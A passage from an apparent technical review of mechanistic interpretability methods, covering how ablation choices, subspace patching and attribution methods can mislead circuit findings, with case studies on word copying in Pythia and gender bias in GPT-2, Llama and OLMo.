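Experimenters can make an ablation finer by targeting a smaller unit (a head instead of a layer, or a feature instead of a head), one edge instead of a component's whole output, or one token position instead of all of them. They can also measure the effect on one class of prompts instead of averaging across classes. Each choice isolates one part of a summed effect, and that part can have the opposite sign to the total.

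### Ranking by absolute effect

Many searches, like the one for demographic features in Gemma-2, rank components by the absolute size of their effect and so mix those that promote a bias with those that suppress it. Suppose the 0.8 from the rest of the model consists of contributions of +0.7, +0.6 and −0.5. An experimenter who removes all five contributions in order of size will see the bias go up and down:

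| Next contribution removed | Logit difference afterwards |
|---|---|
| +0.9 | 0.1 |
| −0.7 | 0.8 |
| +0.7 | 0.1 |
| +0.6 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.0 |

The experiment can seem to work or fail depending on where the experimenter stops. This may be why corrupting the top-ranked edges increased one measure of nationality bias in GPT-2 Large.

Removing only the contributions that promote the bias avoids the zigzag but can overshoot. Removing contributions of +0.9 and then +0.7 leaves a difference of −0.6, which makes "he" more likely than "she" for nurses. An experimenter who wants a balanced model has to aim for a difference near zero rather than the largest possible reduction.

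### Direct and indirect paths

A component's output can reach the logits directly or through later components, and the two routes can have opposite effects. For example, a head might add 0.6 to the logit difference directly but cause a later MLP block to subtract 0.8.

Removing the head raises the difference by 0.2, so the head seems to suppress the bias. Removing only the edge from the head to the logits lowers the difference by 0.6, and removing only the edge to the MLP block raises it by 0.8. If the effects add, then

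$$\Delta_{\text{node}} = \Delta_{\text{direct}} + \sum_v \Delta_{\text{through } v},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change caused by a removal and $v$ runs over the later components that read the head's output. Self-repair is one case of this, in which the indirect terms offset part of the direct one.

Direct logit attribution multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which words the head promotes. This estimates only the direct term, so a head can promote "she" by this measure even though removing the head makes "she" more likely.

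### One position or one class of prompts

A head can also have opposite effects at different token positions. It might add 0.5 to the logit difference through its output at "nurse" and subtract 0.4 through its output at the last token, "that". Ablating it everywhere would lower the difference by only 0.1. An experimenter who ablates it only at "nurse" would find that it promotes the bias, while one who ablates it only at "that" would find that it suppresses the bias.

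Averaging over prompts can hide an effect completely. Suppose a head raises the logit of "she" by 0.5 relative to "he" after every profession, and an experimenter measures bias as the logit of the stereotyped pronoun minus that of the other. Removing the head lowers the bias by 0.5 on prompts about nurses and raises it by 0.5 on prompts about doctors. With equal numbers of both, the average change is zero, although the head affects every prompt.

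Splitting the prompts can also suggest that a model has separate mechanisms when it has only one. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using rare and common words in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Copying rare and common words

Their main task involves copying, not facts or bias. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word. All the words in a prompt come from the same frequency band, so word frequency can vary while the task stays the same. The four larger models chose the right word at least 92.9% of the time. The smallest did so 30% to 67% of the time, depending on the band.

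Makou and colleagues searched for circuits with ACDC, which deletes edges one by one. They took the replacement activations from a matched prompt that had random words in place of the five repeated ones. They searched in four frequency bands and in a control set sampled by word frequency, using three new sets of prompts for each. This gave 15 circuits per model, or 75 in total.

At first, the circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. Circuits found with rarer words also worked better on common words than circuits found with common words did on rarer ones, by 4.7 to 20.4 percentage points.

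To test whether these differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started from the core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one, and measured accuracy on that condition and on the others. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own condition. The edges that looked specific to rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones.

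A control experiment shows that the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and answering from the table relied on MLP blocks. Edges specific to one of these rules gave no benefit on the other.

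They also repeated the main analysis on subject-verb agreement, where the gain on other conditions was 94% to 99% of the gain on the edges' own condition. However, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on that task, and the advantage in transferring from rare to common words reversed in four of the five models. The larger rare-word circuits and the transfer advantage therefore seem specific to the copying task.

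Pooling results can create a pattern as well as hide one. Across all five Pythia models, the relative size of a circuit correlated at 0.96 with the share of its edges found in every condition, but within single models the average correlation was 0.01.

### Keeping components or keeping edges

Makou and colleagues also tested the shared core in two ways. In the edge-level test, they kept only the selected edges and replaced the activations on all others. In the node-level test, which they call source-level, they kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge.

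| Model | Full circuit, selected edges | Shared core, selected edges | Shared core, all outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 41.7% | 29.5% | 51.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.4% | 51.4% | 98.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 93.1% | 41.7% | 99.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 87.9% | 12.4% | 97.4% |

In Pythia-1.4B, the same core has an accuracy of 97.4% under the node-level test and 12.4% under the finer test. The node-level test is more lenient because it can keep many edges that the search did not select. A head in the first of this model's 24 layers has 392 outgoing edges, one to each of the 17 components in every later layer and one to the logits. If the search selects one of these edges, the node-level test keeps the other 391 too.

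The core's components are therefore almost sufficient for the task, but the selected edges between them are not. When a paper presents a circuit of edges, keeping whole components tests a weaker claim than the claim that those edges are sufficient. A slightly less strict core, made of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, does pass the edge-level test in the four larger models, where it recovered at least 99% of the gap between the original core and the full circuit.

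Makou and colleagues recommend treating the node-level score as an upper bound. This holds in their results but not necessarily in general, because if some of the extra edges suppress the right answer, keeping them will lower the score.

### A direction that reverses under zero ablation

The edges found in only one condition had a small but statistically significant advantage on that condition in all five models. Makou and colleagues tested whether the advantage remained when they changed the replacement value. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding these edges to the core. The first number in each cell is for the edges' own condition, and the second is for the other conditions.

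| Model | Matched prompt | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | +12.2 / +9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 | +11.5 / +9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | +30.4 / +28.2 | +12.7 / +12.7 | +40.1 / +38.6 |
| Pythia-410M | +45.0 / +43.4 | +0.1 / +0.2 | +36.1 / +29.3 |
| Pythia-1B | +51.3 / +48.5 | +0.1 / +0.1 | +42.7 / +35.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +75.6 / +73.3 | +0.4 / +0.3 | +14.1 / +9.3 |

With zero ablation, the advantage reverses in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, where the edges help other conditions slightly more than their own. Makou and colleagues take this as evidence that the original advantage came from the replacement values rather than from specialised computation.

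The reversal is too small to support a strong conclusion. Each model had 15 circuits, each tested on 225 prompts, so a gain of 0.1 percentage points is about three more right answers out of 3,375. Zeroing most of the network had reduced accuracy in the three largest models to almost nothing, so no difference could appear. Zero ablation also affects more positions. The matched prompts differ only in the last five of 21 positions, so using them changes activations directly only at those five, whereas zeroing an edge changes it at every position.

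In the three largest models, mean ablation gave a larger advantage on the edges' own condition than matched prompts did, at 4.8 to 6.9 points compared with 1.6 to 2.8. The mean-ablation advantage was not statistically significant, but Makou and colleagues warn, about the grammar task, that two methods do not necessarily disagree when only one gives a significant result. There may therefore be a little specialisation. This would not change the main finding, because most of the gain carries over to other conditions wherever accuracy is high enough to measure it.

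The reversal is larger in Pythia-70M, where adding the same kind of edges raised accuracy by about 12 points with matched prompts and lowered it by about 12 with zero ablation. An experimenter who used only zero ablation would conclude that these edges hurt performance on the task.

The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions, because ACDC keeps or deletes each edge at all positions at once. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, the transfer test would not detect the difference. When Makou and colleagues estimated each position's contribution separately, they found statistically reliable but very small differences between bands.

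### Implied and stated gender

In 2026, a master's student posted an experiment on GPT-2 small in which a set of attention heads seemed to matter for one class of prompt but not the other. The first class had 20 prompts that implied gender through names, such as "Alice gave Bob the book because", which should continue with "she". The second had 20 prompts that used neutral names and stated the gender, such as "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because". The student picked five heads by activation patching on the first class and set their outputs to zero.

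For prompts that imply gender, the ablation lowered the average logit difference between the right and wrong pronoun from +0.107 to −0.038. For prompts that state it, the student reports that the same ablation slightly raised the difference by 0.067. The student concludes that GPT-2 small uses different mechanisms for the two kinds of prompt.

The change of sign for implied gender means little, because the model had almost no preference to begin with. If "he" and "she" were the only options, the fall in logit difference from 0.107 to −0.038 would lower the right pronoun's probability from 52.7% to 49.1%. In the IOI task, GPT-2 small starts with an average logit difference of about 3.5, so the same fall of 0.145 would leave the right name about 29 times as probable as the wrong one.

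The average is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 prompts. If the logit difference varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average would be 0.11, as large as the starting value. The change caused by the ablation could vary less, since the prompts are the same before and after, but the post doesn't include the spread of the changes or an ablation of five random heads. After the ablation, the model also often predicted a name instead of a pronoun, so the comparison of "he" with "she" often involved words the model would not have chosen.

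A more basic problem with the result for stated gender is that its numbers are inconsistent. The student gives the logit difference on these prompts as 0.574 before the ablation and 0.359 after it, a fall of 0.215, which is larger than the fall for implied gender. But the reported change is a rise of 0.067, which requires a starting value of 0.292. The other ablations on these prompts imply the same starting value. If the correct starting value is 0.574, the five heads matter for both kinds of prompt, and the contrast between the two kinds disappears.

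The experiment may also include a case of opposing paths. By direct logit attribution, two of the five heads pushed towards the wrong pronoun, with average contributions of −0.79 and −0.54. Removing both should then have raised the logit difference, but the difference fell by 0.085. The heads may help indirectly more than they harm directly, and the student suggests that they suppress a competing signal. Cutting their edges to the logits separately from their edges to later components would test this.

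### Patching a direction inside a component

Researchers can go below heads and neurons to single directions in a component's activation. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, an experimenter takes the activation $a_B$ on one prompt and replaces only the part that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part of $a_A$, the activation on another prompt:

$$a' = a_B + (v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B)\,v.$$

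DAS, the search that separated a city's country from its continent, can train $v$ so that this patch changes the answer in the intended way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that turns its input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

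$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ combines the disconnected and dormant numbers. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden numbers from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for an input of 5, as if the direction carried the input, but the patch works by using the variation in the disconnected number to switch on the dormant one.

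An ablation can also make this direction appear necessary even though the network never uses it. For an input of 4, setting the activation along the direction to zero changes the hidden numbers from $(4, 0, 4)$ to $(2, -2, 4)$, and the output falls from 4 to 0.

MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each block projects 3,072 neurons down to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the IOI task to find a direction for the order of the two names, once in the MLP block of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the share of the original logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

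| Patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP block has a large effect, but patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a "disconnected" part, which cannot influence the output by itself. The residual stream direction has neither problem. Every part of the residual stream connects to something later in the model, so "disconnected" there means that the name mover heads' queries do not read that part.

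Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices and found a direction in its activations with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that a patch can succeed even if the block has learned nothing about the task.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction in an MLP block could make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole block. They also showed that a ROME edit is often nearly equivalent to intervening on one such direction. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had found little effect.

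### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the term "illusion". They argue that these effects reflect how networks represent information in combinations of neurons.

They first object that the test rejects good directions. In the three-number network, the right direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They explain that inputs naturally cause variation in dimensions that don't affect later layers, so a faithful direction can include some of those dimensions.

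The general point is sound, but the example works only if the shortened vector is not rescaled. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the vector spans, which requires a vector of length 1. With the vector rescaled, the output is 5 and the right direction passes the test. The misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes, because only one direction affects the output of a network with a single output number. The small network therefore cannot show whether the test works, and the evidence has to come from real models.

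Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% fall in the logit difference could mean a change in probability from 50.5% to 50.25%. That would be a fair criticism of the pronoun experiment, where the starting preference was tiny. In the IOI task, however, a 46.7% fall from 3.5 reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to 6.5:1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one block.

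Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS could then succeed by finding any direction that produces "Rome", even one unrelated to how the model stores locations. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many facts and testing on others. Their objection undermines the experiment as a test of DAS, but it also supports the warning that a successful patch does not show where a fact is stored.

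Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another interpretation, in which the MLP block contains two directions that both encode the order of the names and normally cancel. Patching one would then reveal a real part of the computation, as removing one feature did in the nurse example. They find it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would contain such a pair, and their result with random weights makes this objection convincing.

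Later papers have not ended the dispute. *Parasite Features* (2026) treats such directions as spurious and argues that any pair of directions meeting certain geometric conditions will pass the usual patching test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites evidence that several algorithms can match the same network under these tests. Checking for unusually large activations may not help either, because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, a patch along a learned direction never changes the activation by more than a patch of the whole activation would.

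### When to trust the finer result

The output of an MLP block is a linear function of its neurons' activations, so the contributions of any set of perpendicular directions that covers the whole activation add up to the block's output. By choosing different directions, an experimenter can split a total of 0.2 into +0.9 and −0.7, or into +5.0 and −4.8, so checking that the finer effects add up to the coarse one is not enough to justify a particular split.

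Opposing effects are therefore easier to trust when the model's architecture fixes the parts, as it does for heads and edges. Features depend on the sparse autoencoder's training. If separately trained autoencoders give the same opposing contributions, the cancellation is more likely to be a property of the model. A large effect from a direction trained to change the answer is weak evidence that the model uses that direction, because the training optimizes for a large effect whether or not it does. The checks on the residual stream are more informative, since the effect there remained both after removing the disconnected part and when patching the whole activation.

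Control interventions of the same size also help. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) removed small groups of directions from Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the group for months lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, and removing the group for weekdays lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing the other concept's group, or subtracting a random vector of the same length, changed almost nothing, so the size of the intervention cannot explain the drops. However, a random vector is unlikely to activate a dormant pathway, so this control does not rule out such a pathway.

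Sometimes the coarser result is the better guide because the finer units are too small to show an effect. Wu and colleagues used DAS to transfer the order of the names in GPT-2 small and counted how often the model switched to the other name. Using a direction in the attention output of layer 8, it switched in about 48% of cases. The rate was about 0% for a direction in any single head of that layer, and less than 20% for the two most important heads together. Testing only single heads by this measure would have missed a signal that the layer carries as a whole.

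The coarse result is also the right one when the question is about the whole component. If a developer deletes the head in the nurse example, the logit difference will fall by 0.2, however large the opposing contributions inside the head are. If the aim is to remove as much of the bias as possible, removing only the first feature works better, but the head-level result doesn't show this.

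## Testing whether a located circuit is specific and stable

If removing a component reduces bias after "nurse", the experimenter still has to check that the model still predicts "she" after "sister". They should also check whether a new search finds the same component when the sentences are reworded or the model has had some unrelated training. Published circuits for bias often do badly on one of these checks.

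### Circuits for stereotyped and factual gender

Veloso and Schütze tested specificity in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. Their benchmark, GKnow, contains pronoun prompts, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't" and "The sister is nice, isn't", and prompts that ask for the gender directly, such as "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:". They used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 prompts for these experiments and kept a tenth of the 6,992 for testing.

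They ranked edges by EAP-IG and added them 10,000 at a time (less than 1% of the total in these models) until the circuit was at least 80% faithful. They then ran the circuit for one kind of prompt on the other kinds.

In Llama, the circuit for stating a gender based on a stereotype was 100% faithful on prompts such as "She identifies as", where the pronoun gives the gender. Circuits for words like "sister" also preserved most of the model's behaviour on stereotyped prompts. The kind of answer required made a small difference: circuits for stating a gender averaged 77.2% faithfulness on prompts that call for a gender and 72.9% on prompts that call for a pronoun.

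The search method may have produced some of this overlap. For both "nurse" and "sister", the corrupted prompt contains an explicitly male word. Both searches therefore select edges that respond to explicitly gendered words, and they can select the same edges even if the model processes stereotypes separately.

### Zeroing 50 neurons

The neuron experiment avoids this problem because it needs no corrupted prompts. Veloso and Schütze ranked MLP neurons with the score that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. They used only prompts that ask for a gender based on a stereotype, as a developer trying to reduce bias might. They then set the top neurons to zero or to their mean activation.

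The table gives the results for 50 neurons. The "expected" word is the stereotyped or factually correct one, and the neutral word is "they" or "person". The three figures in each set add up to about 100, so they are shares of the probability assigned to these three words, not of the model's total probability.

| Model | Stereotyped: expected | Stereotyped: opposite | Stereotyped: neutral | Factual: expected | Factual: opposite | Factual: neutral |
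|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, intact | 67.66 | 28.90 | 3.43 | 91.49 | 7.17 | 1.33 |
| Llama, zero ablation | 47.03 | 23.81 | 29.16 | 79.86 | 12.38 | 7.77 |
| Llama, mean ablation | 61.52 | 31.16 | 7.33 | 88.20 | 9.69 | 2.11 |
| OLMo, intact | 63.66 | 26.62 | 9.72 | 90.07 | 7.95 | 1.98 |
| OLMo, mean ablation | 49.77 | 32.76 | 17.47 | 57.53 | 24.99 | 17.48 |

On stereotyped prompts, zero ablation in Llama lowered the expected word's share by 20.6 points and the opposite-gender word's share by 5.1 points, while the neutral word gained 25.7 points. On factual prompts, the expected word lost 11.6 points. The neutral word gained 6.4 of those points and the wrong-gender word gained 5.2, so the ablation made Llama more likely to use "he" for a sister.

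The stereotype looks less affected when one compares only the two gendered words. The intact model favoured the expected gender by about 2.3 to 1 on stereotyped prompts and 12.8 to 1 on factual ones. After zero ablation, the ratios were 2.0 and 6.5. These figures are rough because they are ratios of averages, but they suggest that the ablation weakened factual gender more than it weakened the stereotype.

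The gain for the neutral word is also hard to judge. "They" is a reasonable pronoun for a nurse, but "person" does not answer a question about someone's gender. The table combines the two cases, so it does not show how much of the gain is an improvement.

### Why a bias benchmark would miss the damage

Judged only on the stereotyped prompts, this ablation appears to work. Llama preferred the stereotyped word on 78.75% of them before the ablation and 52.50% after it, close to StereoSet's ideal of 50%. The probability gap between masculine and feminine words fell from 21.81 to 7.45 points.

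The ablation also made Llama rank a wrong word first on about 10% of the factual prompts, all of which it had previously got right. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 80 stereotyped and 182 factual prompts, which would mean 21 fewer stereotyped choices and 19 new factual errors.

Veloso and Schütze also tested the ablation on 104 StereoSet items about gender. The stereotyped option's share fell from 65.26% to 62.60% and the anti-stereotyped option's share rose slightly. Both changes would improve a score on a bias benchmark, but neither was statistically significant.

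A third benchmark, DiFair, contains sentences with and without gender cues. Zeroing ten neurons in Llama reduced the gap between masculine and feminine words from 45.57 to 40.31 points on sentences with cues, where the model should have a preference. On neutral sentences, where the ablation was meant to reduce the gap, it fell only from 6.48 to 5.84, which was not significant. The ablation therefore had a clearer effect on the sentences it should have left alone.

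On factual prompts, the gap between masculine and feminine words fell by 59%, from 43.77 to 18.03 points, but the gap between the shares in the table fell by only about 20%. The simplest explanation is that the three candidate words together lost much of their probability to other words.

A separate test on OLMo supports this. Veloso and Schütze zeroed five neurons and counted the kinds of words among the ten most probable continuations of stereotyped pronoun prompts. Personal pronouns fell from 308 occurrences to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. The neurons seem to help the model produce a pronoun at all, which cannot be seen by comparing "she" with "he".

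### How far the result depends on the ablation

In Llama, mean ablation had a smaller effect than zero ablation and changed which words gained probability. On stereotyped prompts, mean ablation raised the neutral word by only 3.9 points and the opposite-gender word by 2.3, whereas zero ablation lowered the opposite-gender word by 5.1. Much of the apparent shift towards neutral language therefore depended on using zero as the replacement value.

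Mean ablation harmed OLMo more on factual prompts, where the expected word lost 32.5 points, than on stereotyped ones, where it lost 13.9. After ablation, OLMo favoured the correct gender on factual prompts by only 2.3 to 1, about as strongly as the intact model favoured the stereotype.

Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed none of the average shares by more than 0.02 points, so the number of neurons zeroed cannot explain the effect. This control is fairly easy to pass, because a random neuron may be almost inactive on these prompts. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers, with activations similar to those of the located neurons, would be a harder test.

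Veloso and Schütze also tested neurons that appeared only in the set for stereotyped gender prompts. Zeroing 50 of these slightly raised the expected word's share on both stereotyped and factual prompts and changed none of the model's choices. This suggests that the neurons with a strong effect on the stereotype are the ones the model also uses for factual gender. But excluding the shared neurons may have left only neurons with lower attribution scores, which would probably have weaker effects.

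One of the shared neurons, in the last layer of OLMo, shows why such an overlap might arise. When active, it lowers the scores of "she", "her" and "woman". A neuron this close to the output can affect the choice of pronoun whether the model inferred the gender from "nurse" or from "sister". The two inferences could still use different components in earlier layers. That may explain the better result in Gemma-2, where Shan and Mueller removed features at the profession or name and lowered gender bias with little loss of accuracy on names.

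### Damage to grammar and entity recognition

An ablation can also damage abilities unrelated to gender. Chandna and colleagues corrupted the edges they had linked to bias, then tested the models on two other tasks. In CoLA, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and in CoNLL-2003, it identifies names of people, places and organisations. The table gives the change in performance on each.

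| Template used to find the edges | GPT-2 small: grammar | GPT-2 small: names | GPT-2 Large: grammar | GPT-2 Large: names | Llama-2: grammar | Llama-2: names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −22.6% | −20.4% | −3.1% | −6.0% | −2.1% | −0.01% |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −18.1% | −12.6% | −4.7% | −3.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |
| "The doctor … everyone scolded" | −0.7% | −2.7% | −6.4% | −0.2% | −5.7% | −6.3% |
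| "The doctor … everyone praised" | −2.6% | −2.8% | −10.0% | −1.2% | −7.1% | −3.9% |

In GPT-2 small, corrupting the 400 nationality edges lowered grammar performance by a fifth, while corrupting the 400 gender edges had little effect. Because the two sets are the same size, each serves as a control for the other, and the comparison shows that corrupting 400 edges does not always cause such a large drop.

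The pattern does not hold in the larger models. In GPT-2 Large and Llama-2, the gender edges mattered more for grammar than the nationality edges did. In GPT-2 Large, corrupting the gender edges lowered grammar performance by a larger percentage than it lowered the measured bias. Side effects found in one model therefore do not reliably predict those in another, even for the same kind of bias.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that bias and general language ability share important edges. That is plausible, but their method also inserts activations from a corrupted version of each test sentence, and this false information could cause some of the damage to language ability. Setting the same edges to their mean activation would help distinguish the two explanations.

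### Specificity across unrelated tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether circuits are specific to a task. It compares six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. It does not cover social bias. The five models are versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

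For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the experimenters kept the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. They included a unit in the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of these sets. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

Let $\text{acc}_A(S)$ be the accuracy on task $A$ after the removal of units $S$, let $S_A$ be the circuit for task $A$, and let $R$ be a random set with the same number and types of units. Then

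$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_A(R) - \text{acc}_A(S_A)}{\text{acc}_A(\varnothing)}.$$

If $\Delta_A(B)$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after the removal of task $B$'s circuit, then

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A(A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A(B).$$

For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. The study also measures reuse, which is the share of a prompt's top units that belong to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts.

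| Units | Attribution method | Reuse (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

RelP (relevance patching) resembles gradient attribution but changes the rules of the backward pass. Under both methods, circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but only slightly specific. Circuits of neurons are much more specific, but few of their neurons appear across different prompts. Mean ablation gave similar results, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 points for neurons.

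The lack of specificity among larger components partly follows from how EAP-IG ranks them. For addition in Gemma-2-2B, the top 24 components on a typical prompt include almost all of the model's 26 MLP blocks and usually no heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 70 include all 28 MLP blocks. If the circuits for most tasks contain most MLP blocks, removing any one of them will ruin performance on most tasks. The small gap therefore does not show that individual heads lack specific roles.

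The results for addition give some evidence that components can have task-specific roles. The experimenters compared pairs of circuits and removed only the components that one circuit contained and the other did not. The components specific to addition accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

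*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* answers a different question from GKnow, so their neuron results need not conflict. It mostly compares tasks that have little in common. The main exception is its two sets of science questions, the only pair whose neuron circuits overlap noticeably. Stereotyped and factual gender are similarly close, so a set of neurons that affects gender but not arithmetic could still affect both "nurse" (stereotyped) and "sister" (factual).

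The study also found that EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks for different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical sets. Two of GKnow's gender circuits could therefore share many components just because most tasks need them. GKnow lacks a control that runs its gender circuits on an unrelated task, which would show how much of their cross-task faithfulness is specific to gender. The overlap between edge circuits may be lower, since edges are finer units.

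### Circuits that describe the template

A circuit can recur across prompts because it represents what the prompts have in common, such as their wording. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports 256 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B that recur in at least half of the IOI prompts. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less probable.

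The paper concludes that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. The same could happen in a study of bias. If every prompt has the form "The [profession] said that", averaging attribution scores over professions may rank components that process "said that" above those that distinguish a nurse from a doctor. Testing with a different sentence could reveal this mistake, but changing only the profession would not.

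Chandna and colleagues compared the top edges for their four templates. The two gender templates have the same structure and shared many edges, although one describes a mistake and the other a miracle. The two nationality templates shared few edges. One of them adds the phrase "As expected," which changes the sentence's structure but barely changes its meaning. The edges may therefore depend more on the form of a sentence than on the bias it reveals.

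They also found little or no overlap between edges for nationality and edges for gender, and concluded that representations of bias are "modular and specialized". The comparison only weakly supports this conclusion. If two wordings of the same nationality prompt also share few edges, a lack of overlap cannot show that the two biases are separate. The prompts also differ in the type of answer expected, which is usually a description for one kind and a person or pronoun for the other.

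### Fine-tuning on Shakespeare

Chandna and colleagues found that the top edges changed noticeably after they fine-tuned all three models on either of two kinds of text. One set said positive things about every nationality, and the other was Shakespeare, which had nothing to do with the test prompts. By their account, the Shakespeare training left the models' bias unchanged. If the top edges carried that bias, one might expect them to have stayed the same after that training.

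A list of edges found in one version of a model, such as a published circuit, may therefore be out of date after further training, even if the model behaves as before. A changed list does not prove that the mechanism moved, however, because if many edges have nearly equal scores, a small change in the weights can alter which ones make the list.

Repeating the search on new prompts in the unchanged model would show how much the list of edges varies without fine-tuning. Ablating the original edges in the fine-tuned model would also help. If bias still falls by the same amount, those edges still matter, whatever their new ranks. Makou and colleagues used this kind of transfer test in Pythia and found that edges seemingly specific to rare words were almost as useful for common ones. Chandna and colleagues' overlap counts could miss a similar result.

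Different attribution methods can produce different circuits from the same model and prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task overlap by 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

Circuits also become less consistent as a model trains. In OLMo-2-1B, reuse was highest within the first 32 billion training tokens and declined over the rest of pretraining.

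### Is there a layer for bias?

Some earlier work looked for a single layer that holds social bias. In *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Chen, Li and colleagues adapted causal tracing to stereotypes in BERT-base. They ran the model on a biased statement about one group, changed the group (for example, from "Mom" to "Dad"), then restored one layer's original state. Restoring the last of the model's 12 layers recovered the biased description best on average.

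They then attached a small network to one layer at a time and trained it to make the biased statement and its counterpart equally probable while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original ones. Attached to the last layer, the network lowered the gender stereotype score on StereoSet from 60.28 to 51.16. The model kept 95.83% of its predictions on facts that distinguish the groups, such as mothers giving birth. At layers 6 to 10, counting from 0, the network also reduced bias but changed many more of these predictions. At layers 1 to 5, it hardly reduced bias.

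Chen and colleagues take the agreement between the two experiments as evidence that the last layer stores the bias. But the last layer has an advantage in both. Restoring its state at the position of the prediction restores the answer, wherever the model first computed it. A network attached there can also change the answer without disturbing later layers. The loss of facts in layers 6 to 10 is more informative because it suggests that editing the middle of the network affects both kinds of association.

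In GPT-2 small, Chandna and colleagues found the important edges mainly in layers 2 to 6, whereas Chintam and colleagues found heads mostly in the last four layers. The studies used different prompts and interventions, which may explain the disagreement.

### Six checks for a localisation claim

Suppose an experimenter has used prompts about professions to find 50 neurons that seem to carry gender bias. Each check below tests for a different way the claim could be wrong.

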